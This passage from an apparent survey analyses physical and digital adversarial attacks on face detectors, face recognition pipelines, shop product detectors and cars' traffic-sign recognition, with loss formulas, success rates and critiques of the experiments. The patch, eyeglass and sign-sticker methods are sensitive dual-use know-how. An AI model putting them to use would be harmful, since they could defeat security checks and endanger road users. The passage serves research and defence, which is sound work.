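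A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so *AdvSerial* also has a loss term that gives more weight to frames that follow an unbroken run of misses. With DeepSORT, which relies on detections, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74. With SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching their appearance and needs no detector, it grew only from 6 to 8.

### A face that people don't notice

McCoyd and Wagner tried physical attacks before EOT existed. Their pixel-by-pixel search, described earlier, used only the yes-or-no output of Viola-Jones. None of the resulting pictures worked when they displayed them on a tablet and filmed the screen with a webcam.

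They therefore measured how the tablet and webcam altered test images and simulated those effects. The simulation enlarges the picture, brightens its centre, changes the contrast, blurs it and adds random noise. After each pixel change, they ran the picture through the simulation ten times and kept the change only if Viola-Jones found the face all ten times.

The rule has to be this strict because the search tries thousands of changes. If a change leaves the face detectable with probability q, it passes all ten tests with probability q¹⁰. For q = 0.5, that is about 0.1%, whereas a rule of four out of five would accept the change 19% of the time. With the looser rule, the search would eventually accept a bad change by luck, and McCoyd and Wagner found that it could not recover from this. Repeating the test also turns a yes-or-no answer into a rough measure of confidence, which gives the search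 some of the information a gradient would provide.

On the real tablet and webcam, Viola-Jones detected one of the final pictures 97% of the time and a picture from later in the same search 70% of the time. The two researchers, again the only judges, thought both pictures looked more like abstract dot art than faces. The attack failed when they blended the photograph towards a picture of granite instead of plain white. The webcam detection rate had dropped to zero by step 6,000, but people could still recognise the face until about step 9,000.

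The abstract describes the images as printed and photographed, but the experiment used a tablet in a low-glare box with a fixed camera. It therefore tested the effects of a screen and a camera, but not changes in distance, angle or lighting.

### Attacking MTCNN through its first network

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues wanted to hide a real face from MTCNN with black-and-white printed patterns on a surgical mask or on the cheeks. They considered attacking P-Net's face scores, P-Net's box positions, O-Net's output or the whole cascade, and chose P-Net's face scores as the least demanding option.

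Attacking P-Net alone avoids the thresholds, NMS and cropping between the networks. Because of these steps, a tiny change in the image can add a window to R-Net's input or remove one, and the gradient doesn't reflect such jumps.

P-Net runs on every level of the image pyramid, and attacking all of them would have taken too much computation, so Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only three scales. They used the crops that P-Net passed on to R-Net to pick the scale that contributed most to detecting the face. To this they added either the scales directly above and below it or two slightly different sizes that the pyramid doesn't contain. With the usual scaling factor of 0.709, three neighbouring scales cover about a twofold range of face sizes.

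The loss adds up the three scales:

L = Σᵢ L_face,i + α · L_smooth + β · L_black

L_face,i penalises high face probabilities at scale i, and L_smooth is total variation. L_black is the sum of 1 − p over the pattern's pixels, where p is 0 for black and 1 for white. It reduces the amount of black so that a patterned mask looks less unusual. The optimisation used photographs with different head positions and brightness instead of purely synthetic transformations, and software fitted the flat patterns to the curved face.

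They tested both versions by filming them close up, at medium range and far away. They also varied the pyramid's scale factor, since a pattern might work only at the scales used to optimise it. For each factor, they averaged the miss rate over 1,000 frames. They report that the miss rate rose significantly for both versions, but give the rates only in a graph.

The patterns did not work well on people who were not in the training photographs. This probably has more to do with the training set than with MTCNN. The digital patches that Yang, Wei and colleagues optimised on thousands of different faces did hide new faces.

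### Does a cascade make a detector harder to attack?

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues suggest that nobody had published an attack on MTCNN because its cascade makes it robust. This is only partly right. Leaving aside NMS and the adjustment of boxes between stages, MTCNN finds a face if

max over windows w of min( s₁(w) − 0.6, s₂(w) − 0.7, s₃(w) − 0.7 ) > 0

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores from P-Net, R-Net and O-Net.

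To hide a face, the attacker has to make this expression negative. Taking the minimum makes that easier, because one low score is enough to reject a window and the attacker can choose which network to target. The 2016 attack that hid faces from Viola-Jones also targeted only the first stage. If each of three networks independently missed an attacked face half the time, the cascade would find it only 12.5% of the time.

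Hiding a face is harder because the detector takes the maximum score over many overlapping windows and scales, so the attacker must lower all of the high scores, but this is also true of single-stage detectors. P-Net's low resolution may also help the defender. A patch a quarter as wide as the face covers only about 3 by 3 pixels of P-Net's 12-pixel window, which leaves the attacker little detail to work with. But a pattern that coarse also has little fine detail to lose when it is printed and photographed.

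The difficulty of computing a gradient through the whole cascade doesn't protect it if the attacker doesn't need that gradient. Still, the experiment doesn't show that MTCNN is easier to attack than other detectors, because Kaziakhmedov and colleagues didn't attack R-Net or O-Net separately or try the same method on a single-network detector.

Having multiple stages helps the defender against creation attacks, because a false face has to pass all of them. McCoyd and Wagner got around this by starting from a photograph of a real face, which already passed every stage of Viola-Jones, so their search only had to keep the image passing.

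## Tests on commercial products and deployed systems

Anyone testing a commercial product does not have access to its weights, scores or score threshold. Often the only output is a box on the screen or no box. An attack developed on surrogate models must still work on the product's own model after being printed and captured by a camera.

Ma and colleagues had 17 participants wear black-and-white patches on their cheeks to test four phones, a laptop, two apps and a surveillance camera. All their success rates come from publicly available research detectors, which they also tested.

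### Spreading attention away from the face

Instead of lowering face scores directly, the attack flattens a heat map of the places that matter most to the detector. For each photograph and surrogate, Ma and colleagues take the highest face probability y and compute

H = max(0, Σᵣ αᵣ Aᵣ)

where Aᵣ is channel r of the surrogate's feature grid and αᵣ is the average of ∂y/∂Aᵣ over all positions. They add up the heat maps of three surrogates (MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes) and minimise

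(1/N) Σᵢ ‖clip(Hᵢ − mean(Hᵢ))‖ + γ · L_smooth

over N photographs. L_smooth is total variation, and "clip" turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Only places hotter than the average therefore add to the loss. If a map has four cells with values of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5, all of it from the first cell. A map with 0.3 in every cell has a loss of 0.

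The idea resembles dispersion reduction, which flattens a classifier's features, but it adds a new loss built on the surrogates' combined heat maps. The method uses gradients both to build the heat maps and to update the patch with MI-FGSM, although Ma and colleagues present heat maps as an alternative to gradients, which they expect to transfer poorly.

To make the patches, a participant sticks a 5 by 6 centimetre square on each cheek and poses for eight photographs at different distances, angles and light levels. Software then optimises the pattern inside the squares for at least 2,000 steps, which takes about 15 minutes. Each person gets their own patches, so the attack has to generalise to new detectors but not to new faces.

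### Success rates on research detectors

Ma and colleagues measured their attack's success rate on two detectors they hadn't used as surrogates, Light-DSFD and Yoloface. They took 200 photographs of people wearing patches at each of three distances. At 60 centimetres, the success rate reached 97.5% (195 of 200). The attack beat both earlier methods they tried, including the MTCNN patch of Kaziakhmedov and colleagues.

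Using several surrogates helped a lot. At 60 centimetres, adding PyramidBox to MTCNN improved the result by 40%, and adding FaceBoxes improved it by another 12%. Other combinations of three surrogates worked about equally well.

They also filmed four videos and ran a single detector on them, with a score threshold they considered typical of commercial systems.

| Video | Frames | Frames with a detected face |
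|---|---|---|
| No patches, 30 to 90 cm | 647 | 647 (100%) |
| Patches, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Patches, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Patches, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |

The detector finds the face more often as the distance grows, probably because the camera captures less of the pattern. Even a few detected frames can matter because a face recognition system may need only one good crop to attempt a match, although the patches would still cover the cheeks in that crop.

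For six newer detectors, including RetinaFace and SCRFD, Ma and colleagues report how much the patches lowered average confidence, not how many faces went undetected. The patches worked on most of the detectors, but YOLO8Face and DBFace partly resisted them in good light. Both detectors failed in the dark, though darkness lowers confidence even without patches.

The patches have to be large, since their effect on three of these detectors dropped quickly when Ma and colleagues reduced the width from 5 centimetres to 4 and then 3. Patches near the eyes worked better than patches near the mouth, and colour made them less effective. A version disguised as the decoration on a medical mask was only slightly less successful against Yoloface.

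### Example pictures from products

The evidence for the commercial products consists mostly of example pictures of the same person without patches, with random patches and with adversarial patches. The Windows 10 camera app and the camera apps of the four phones (Samsung, iPhone, Xiaomi and Vivo) drew a box around the face without patches and with random ones, but not with adversarial ones. With the adversarial patches, the photo app B612 stopped applying its beauty filter, Alipay's face payment displayed a message that it had detected no face, and the surveillance camera, meant to screen visitors for fever, stopped measuring temperature.

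As a control, Ma and colleagues tried random patches in ten different textures. None hid the face, so covering the cheeks isn't enough. They describe the results as consistent across participants and conditions, but don't report the number of attempts or failures for any product, so the 97.5% can't be used as a success rate for phones or surveillance cameras.

The patches also failed to defeat the iPhone's face unlocking, which projects infrared dots to measure the face's 3D shape. They disrupted unlocking on the other three phones, which rely on an ordinary camera. Since the patches hide a face, they presumably kept the owner from unlocking the phone rather than letting a stranger unlock it.

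It is hard to judge an attack's strength from a missing box alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the score may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 or only from 0.55 to 0.45, and in the second case a small change in lighting could restore the detection. The detector may even have found the face before a later quality filter discarded it. The results also apply only to the software installed at the time. The four phones came out in 2018 and 2019, and an update can replace a detector without the user noticing.

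### How often products miss a face without an attack

Such results would be easier to judge if we knew how often commercial software fails to detect an ordinary face, but official tests usually measure the whole search. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that 0.2% of searches failed in one round of its tests, compared with 4% in 2014. A search fails if the software doesn't return the matching face from the database. Missing a face also makes the search fail, so 0.2% is a rough upper limit on missed faces in that test. The figure can't be separated into detection errors and matching errors.

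NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the error rate as a function of the number of people in the database, the number of candidates examined and a threshold, none of which describes the detector. A failure-to-enrol rate, the share of images from which the software can't produce a face vector, would be a closer measure of the detector's performance, although it can include problems other than detection.

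NIST also tested faces with ordinary medical masks. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, accuracy remained significantly lower on covered faces, even after developers had cut their error rates by about a quarter. This result and the 0.2% figure show only how the software performs on people who aren't trying to fool it, because neither involves a deliberate attack on detection.

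### Faces printed on T-shirts

A photograph can be enough for a creation attack on a face detector. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts without optimising them. In their scenario, an attacker with a stolen passport goes to an automated border gate wearing a shirt that shows the passport owner's face, and hides their own face.

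The test used 1,608 images of eight people wearing the shirts in eight poses. Three open-source detectors found the face printed on the shirt in over 99% of images on average, but hiding the wearer's real face was harder.

| Pose | Face | dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | Real | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wearing a face mask | Real | 92.04% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | Real | 0.50% | 10.45% | 11.94% |
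| Hands over the face | Printed | 98.01% | 99.50% | 100% |

A mask does not work against MTCNN and RetinaFace, so the attacker has to cover their whole face, which would look odd at a supervised gate. If a gate detects two faces, it might choose one, take another picture or call a guard, depending on its rules.

The researchers then cropped the printed faces and gave them to two matchers, the open-source ArcFace and an unnamed commercial product. They set the match threshold so that 0.1% of comparisons between different people would match. When the stored image was the picture on the shirt, ArcFace matched 98.9% of the crops and the commercial product 99.6%. With other pictures of the same invented person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%. Software had generated those other pictures from the original, so they may resemble it more than a real passport photograph would. The experiment didn't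 test the commercial product's detector, because the faces were already cropped, and it didn't include a trial at a real gate.

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simple defence. A second detector finds the whole person, and the software measures how far the top of the lowest face lies below the top of the person's bounding box. A face printed on a shirt lies much lower than a real one. This check separated all the T-shirt images from 152 ordinary ones. The best earlier method had an error rate of about 12.5%. It used only the face crop and its depth data, which don't show where the face is on the body.

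The perfect score comes from tests in one room with a white wall and one person in view, against an attacker who doesn't know about the check. An attacker who knows about it could hold the shirt up in front of their face, which would put the printed face at the right height. They could also add a pattern like those described earlier, which hide people from person detectors. If the second detector finds nobody, the published algorithm returns no score, so a gate would have to treat a missing score as a failed check.

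### A laboratory version of an unstaffed shop

Shops without staff use cameras to work out what each customer has taken. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitated such a shop with a shelf, a webcam and detectors they had trained on 21 snacks and 10 fruits. The printed patches targeted a YOLOv5 model whose weights the attacker knew. They hid snacks in 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%. They made the detector report a product that wasn't there in 24.0% of frames for snacks and 44.6% for fruit, and mistake one product for another in only about 10%. Random patches, tested on one snack and one fruit, caused errors in only four and two of 150 frames respectively.

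Na and colleagues tested the black-box attacks only digitally. For each attack, the table shows the share of products that YOLOv5 no longer detected correctly with the better of two starting patterns.

| Patch | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.6% | 39.4% |
| Optimised on Faster R-CNN | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Optimised on a copy of the target | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Optimised on the target | 91.1% | 95.1% |

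Ordinary transfer has only about 16 points more effect than noise. Na and colleagues copied the target by running it on many images and training another detector to reproduce its boxes. Copying seems to help considerably, but the copy was a YOLOv5 model, like the target, while the other surrogate was a Faster R-CNN. A YOLOv5 surrogate trained on ordinary labels would have shown how much of the gain came from copying.

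The copying attack also makes strong assumptions. The copies were trained on the same images as the target, and a customer in a real shop would see a bill rather than bounding boxes. Some shops also weigh products or read RFID tags, and a printed patch can't change a product's weight or its tag.

### Cars that remember signs

The best test of deployed systems so far concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system, and a 2022 attack called FTE fooled one unnamed car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results generalise. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past signs set up on the roof of a car park.

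Wang and colleagues recreated three hiding attacks: FTE, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, and a 2019 attack called SIB. They ran each attack with YOLOv5 and with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They repeated each combination three times.

Only two combinations of attack and surrogate model worked, each in all three runs and both on the same car's stop sign recognition. One was the attack of Eykholt and colleagues with Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB with YOLOv5. FTE failed on every car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between research models.

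Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory. They placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot, whereas a tracker usually drops an object after a few seconds.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed all the way to the sign, while a creation attack has to succeed only once. Suppose the car travels a distance d at speed v and needs t seconds to memorise a sign. It then has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate over the frames in the i-th of n equal stretches of road, Wang and colleagues estimate

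hiding success = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n)

creation success = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

If an approach has five stretches, each with one independent chance of detection, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames succeeds in 0.9⁵ = 59% of approaches, because it must work in all five. A creation attack has to work in only one, so even if it works in just 10% of frames, it succeeds in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of approaches.

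Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to printed signs filmed outdoors, first with the detectors used to optimise the attacks and then with six others.

| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, with memory | Other detectors, frames | Other detectors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
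| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Once memory is taken into account, two of the attacks do better against unfamiliar detectors than against known ones. This is because the formula multiplies the success rates for each stretch of road, so one low rate can sharply reduce the result. Against its known detector, FTE succeeded in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If an attack tends to succeed or fail along the whole approach, as the results of three out of three and none out of three suggest, the formula underestimates the success of hiding attacks.

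Memory is a plausible reason for the low success rate on real cars, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause. Both successful attacks were on a car with this memory, and all six attacks failed on the one car without it. The signs may instead have failed to transfer to the other cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because the cars don't display what they detect in each frame.

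The slow driving also helped the cars, giving them about six times as many chances to memorise the sign as they would have had on an ordinary road. At 5 miles per hour, the limit on the roof, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. They also ran each combination only three times. Even if the runs are independent, three failures are compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The tests already took over two hours per car. Running 30 per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that time.

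## Tests of the whole face recognition pipeline

A face recognition system can fail at the detector or at the matcher. Let d be the probability that the detector misses an attacked face, and m the probability that the attack fools the matcher when the detector does find the face. Then

dodging success = d + (1 − d)m

impersonation success = (1 − d)m

With d = 0.4 and m = 0.9, dodging succeeds 94% of the time and impersonation 54%. In practice, m is usually lower for impersonation, because the attacker has to move the face's vector close to one particular person's.

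If the system raises an alarm when it finds no face, the chance of dodging unnoticed falls to (1 − d)m, or 54% in the example, and hiding from the detector becomes a disadvantage for the attacker. If d rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of dodging rises from 94% to 95% in a system without the alarm but falls from 54% to 45% in a system with it. The chance of impersonation also falls from 54% to 45%.

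The value of m in the formulas must come from faces that have passed through the system's real front end. Many researchers instead give the matcher ready-made crops or whole photographs, which can produce very different results.

### Attacking the detector and the matcher together

Singh and colleagues optimised eyeglass frames against MTCNN and a matcher at the same time. They designed three attacks.

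| Attack | Detector should | Matcher should | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable impersonation | Find the face | Match it with someone else | Large |
| Detectable evasion | Find the face | Not match it with the wearer | Large |
| Undetectable evasion | Miss the face | Not match it with the wearer | Thin |

Each attack runs PGD on a weighted sum, α · L_det + L_match. For impersonation, L_match is the distance ‖f(t) − f(x′)‖ between the vectors of the target person and the altered photograph. For evasion, it is minus the distance to the wearer's registered photograph. To keep the face detectable, the attacker minimises

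L_det = Σ (K − Y)ˢ

where Y is P-Net's face probability in one window, K is a margin, and the sum covers the windows where P-Net found a face in the original photograph. To hide the face, the attacker minimises Σ (Y − K)ˢ instead. With s = 1, the two losses push Y in opposite directions. With s = 2 and the same K they are identical, so one of the attacks would fail. Singh and colleagues don't give the values of s and K they used.

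The table shows P-Net's average face probability, as a range over five people, and the success rate against the whole system.

| Attack | No frame | Unoptimised frame | Optimised frame | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable impersonation | 0.78–0.93 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 | 100% for four people, 67% for one |
| Detectable evasion | 0.71–0.89 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 | 100% |
| Undetectable evasion | 0.74–0.87 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 | 100% |

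A large unoptimised frame pushes the average below P-Net's usual threshold of 0.6, and optimising the frame makes the face detectable again.

The matcher failed every time, so m = 1. For the person with 67% success, the impersonation formula then gives d = 0.33, which contradicts the paper's statement that the detector found the face in every image. For undetectable evasion, m = 1 makes the dodging formula equal 100% whatever d is, so readers can't tell from the overall figure whether attacking the detector helped.

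Singh and colleagues also attacked each component alone. These attacks always fooled their own target but had an overall success rate below 50%. That rate is plausible for impersonation, since a large frame hides the face. But fooling the matcher is enough for dodging without an alarm, so a rate below 50% must mean that Singh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both components.

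The experiment covers only five people, with five photographs each, and tests one detector and one matcher. The attacker knows both networks and draws the frames digitally. If we treat the five people as independent trials, five successes out of five are compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate as low as 55%.

### LowKey: including the front end in the attack

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, included the whole front end in the optimisation. LowKey is a tool that alters the photographs people post of themselves online, so that a company that collects them can't match them with new pictures of the same person. The perturbation is therefore in the stored photograph, and the new picture is unaltered.

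For a single matcher f, the attack maximises, up to a constant factor,

[ ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖² ] / ‖f(A(x))‖ − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here A detects the face, aligns and crops it, and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. G blurs the image, and LPIPS measures how different two images look. LowKey averages the first part over four matchers. The blurred copy makes the attack rely on smooth patterns that remain when software filters the image.

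Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on two commercial services with photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered every stored photograph of 100 of the celebrities, then searched with unaltered ones. The table shows how often the right person was the closest match and how often they were among the closest 50. Fawkes is an earlier tool with the same purpose.

| Search | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
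|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, top 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Amazon database held a million photographs of other people. LowKey only had to make some of those match better than the altered ones, and didn't have to push the similarity below a fixed threshold. The result also depends on altering every stored photograph of a person, which someone with old pictures online can't do.

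LowKey did much worse in a newer test. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that ArcFace still matched 97.4% of LowKey's images with their originals, and FaceNet 47.0%. They resized and centre-cropped the images without aligning them. They compared each image with the photograph it was made from, which is the hardest case for the attacker because only the perturbation differs. When they compared different photographs of the same person, LowKey was about as effective as the better of AuraMask's two kinds of filter.

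### Changing the detector that crops the face

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker knows the matcher but not the front end. They used ArcFace as the matcher throughout, with 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, and compared seven face detectors and four ways of resizing the crop. They ran the LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM attacks; TIP-IM also moves the face's vector towards those of other people. For each front end, they set the match threshold so that 5% of comparisons between different people would match. They did not include alignment.

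The table shows dodging success for LowKey. Rows give the detector used to make the attack, and columns the detector in the attacked system.

| | MTCNN | OpenCV | dlib | MediaPipe | YOLO | CenterFace | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 96% | 47% | 83% | 48% |
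| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 99% | 100% | 53% | 85% | 54% |
| YOLO | 100% | 67% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 84% | 51% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

In the worst cases, changing the detector cut success from 100% to 22%. But in 23 of the 42 pairs of different detectors, success stayed at 90% or more.

Croft and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer less well when two detectors' crops overlap less, though they found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.15). Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks made with OpenCV succeeded 97% of the time on dlib, while attacks made with dlib succeeded only 23% of the time on OpenCV. Crop size may partly explain the difference. Pixels outside the crop don't affect the matcher, so an attack made for a tight crop leaves them almost unchanged, and a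 system with a wider crop takes in some of those pixels.

The match thresholds probably matter too. After attacks made with CenterFace, the average similarity to the original photograph was 0.74 in the MediaPipe system and 0.71 in the OpenCV system. The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the MediaPipe system and 22% of the time against the OpenCV system, so the MediaPipe system apparently has a much higher threshold.

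The resizing method made little difference except for MI-FGSM attacks optimised with nearest-neighbour resizing. These had almost no effect when the system used any of the other three methods, leaving a similarity of 0.99 to the original. Nearest-neighbour resizing uses only a small share of the pixels, so the attack has no gradient for the rest. This can't be the full explanation, because the similarity was still 0.87 when the system also used nearest-neighbour resizing.

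To make the attacks more robust, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of the front end at each step, five with crops from randomly chosen detectors and four with random resizing. On the OpenCV system, this raised the success rate of attacks made with MTCNN from 66% to 90% for LowKey, from 69% to 89% for MI-FGSM and from 84% to 90% for TIP-IM. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 27%, but the largest gain in success rate is 24 points. The randomly chosen detectors came from the same software library as the tested ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar detector.

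The strength of the perturbations is also unclear. Croft and colleagues report limits of 8 and 12, presumably out of 255, and an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels. That ratio corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 60 out of 255, which is more than either limit allows.

### The same photographs through a realistic front end

Alignment makes a matcher more accurate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an experiment in which alignment raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, cutting errors by two thirds. Yet most tests of tools that protect photographs from face recognition omit alignment.

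*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) surveyed the original evaluations of 13 such methods, using the released code where there was any. Only the evaluation of TIP-IM, from 2021, detected and aligned the face. Four cropped the photograph to the detector's box, seven gave the matcher the whole photograph, and one didn't document its procedure. For two of the seven, only the attack code was available. Ten of the 13 used the same four match thresholds. Even so, two papers that tested the same method on the same dataset with these thresholds reported success rates up to 23.7 points apart.

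Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered photographs twice. The first time, they shrank the whole 256 by 256 pixel photograph to the matcher's input size. The second time, they detected the face, aligned it to a standard template and cropped it. An attack succeeded if the matcher no longer matched the photograph with its unaltered original. They also counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the face, in line with the dodging formula.

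They optimised each attack on three matchers and tested it on a fourth, using 1,000 photographs and a separate threshold for each front end.

| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |

MI-FGSM's success rate fell by 30.5 points, more than half, and the budget-allocating attack's fell by 6.9. The budget-allocating attack is the team's own earlier method, which uses a network to decide how much each pixel may change. It has a looser limit than MI-FGSM, since it can change some pixels by about 26 out of 255, compared with 16.

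MI-FGSM's relative loss also depends on how the attacker runs the surrogate matchers. It fell from 56% to 36% when Parlayıcı and colleagues gave each surrogate the input format its developers intended.

Attack success rates fell more on three newer matchers that no attack had used as a surrogate. The average for MI-FGSM fell from 40.9% to 1.9%, and the average for the budget-allocating attack fell from 75.5% to 35.1%.

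### Why alignment weakens the attacks

Cropping removes part of the perturbation, so it might weaken the attacks. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this on 300 photographs by adding the steps of the realistic front end one at a time. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points.

| Step | MI-FGSM | Budget-allocating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the region of the aligned face | −4.7 | −0.4 |
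| Resample at the aligned scale and position | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotate | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Take the landmarks from the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Resampling causes most of the attack's loss of effectiveness. Shrinking the whole photograph to 112 pixels gives one output pixel for every 2.29 input pixels. The aligned crop covers about 199 pixels, which gives one output pixel for every 1.78 input pixels. The face is therefore 1.28 times as large as the attack was designed for, and the software samples it at different positions.

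The perturbation that reaches the matcher depends on which pixels the resizing step samples. Suppose resizing reads every second pixel of a row and the perturbation alternates between +8 and −8, so that the matcher receives +8 everywhere. If the sampling moves by one pixel, the matcher receives −8 everywhere, and if the software averages neighbouring pixels, the matcher receives 0. A perturbation that changes slowly along the row would survive both changes.

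Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the effect of moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel without changing the scale. MI-FGSM's success on one matcher fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any matcher, because most of its perturbation is smooth, but it is sensitive to scale. On the same matcher, its success fell from 95.3% when the face had the expected size to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times as large.

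They then ran one attack in four versions, with a fine or smooth perturbation, spread evenly or concentrated on the face.

| Perturbation | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Loss from a half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, even | 60.1% | 38.4% | 31.2 points |
| Fine, on the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 16.6 points |
| Smooth, even | 41.3% | 31.5% | 0.4 points |
| Smooth, on the face | 91.8% | 87.6% | 0.2 points |

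Smoothness clearly removes the sensitivity to small shifts. Parlayıcı and colleagues also conclude that concentrating the perturbation on the face reduces the loss from alignment. This second conclusion is less certain because the concentrated versions start above 90%, where moderately weakening the attack changes few outcomes, and because their peak changes are twice as large.

### Measuring the gap without a threshold

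Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that the difference between two success rates is small both when an attack almost never works and when it almost always works, so they derived a measure that uses the similarities directly.

Let cos_w and cos_a be the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and its original, with the whole photograph and with the aligned face, and let τ_w and τ_a be the thresholds. Dodging succeeds when the margin τ − cos is positive. Switching from the whole photograph to the aligned face changes the margin by

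(τ_a − τ_w) − (cos_a − cos_w)

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself in both cases, so its margin changes by τ_a − τ_w. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves

Δcos = cos_w − cos_a

A negative value means that the whole-photograph test makes the attack look stronger than it is on an aligned face. Suppose the similarity is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.20 on the whole photograph, while on the aligned face the similarity is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.18. The margin falls from 0.05 to −0.07, a change of −0.12. The difference in thresholds accounts for −0.02 of this change, and Δcos accounts for the other −0.10.

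The table shows both measures for MI-FGSM on 300 photographs as the largest allowed pixel change increases.

| Limit, out of 255 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, whole photograph | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Change in success, points | −2.7 | −11.0 | −22.2 | −20.1 | −10.7 | −5.2 |
| Δcos | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.037 | −0.034 | −0.032 | −0.028 |

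The change in success varies by a factor of eight, although the underlying shift hardly varies.

Δcos doesn't measure how many matches the system will miss, and the same shift can matter more for one matcher than for another. MobileFace, one of the four original matchers, usually shifted in the opposite direction from the other three, so the shifts partly cancel out when averaged over all four.

### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

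A match threshold is valid only for the front end it was set on. A matcher gives whole photographs of different people higher similarity scores than their aligned faces, because the photographs also share backgrounds and framing. Whole photographs therefore need a higher threshold.

Ten of the surveyed methods share the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 at the latest. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared these with thresholds they calculated from unaltered photographs of 500 different people. They set their thresholds so that 1% of the 124,750 possible pairs would match (a false-accept rate of 1%).

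| Matcher | Shared threshold | Correct, aligned | Correct, whole | False accepts, aligned | False accepts, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

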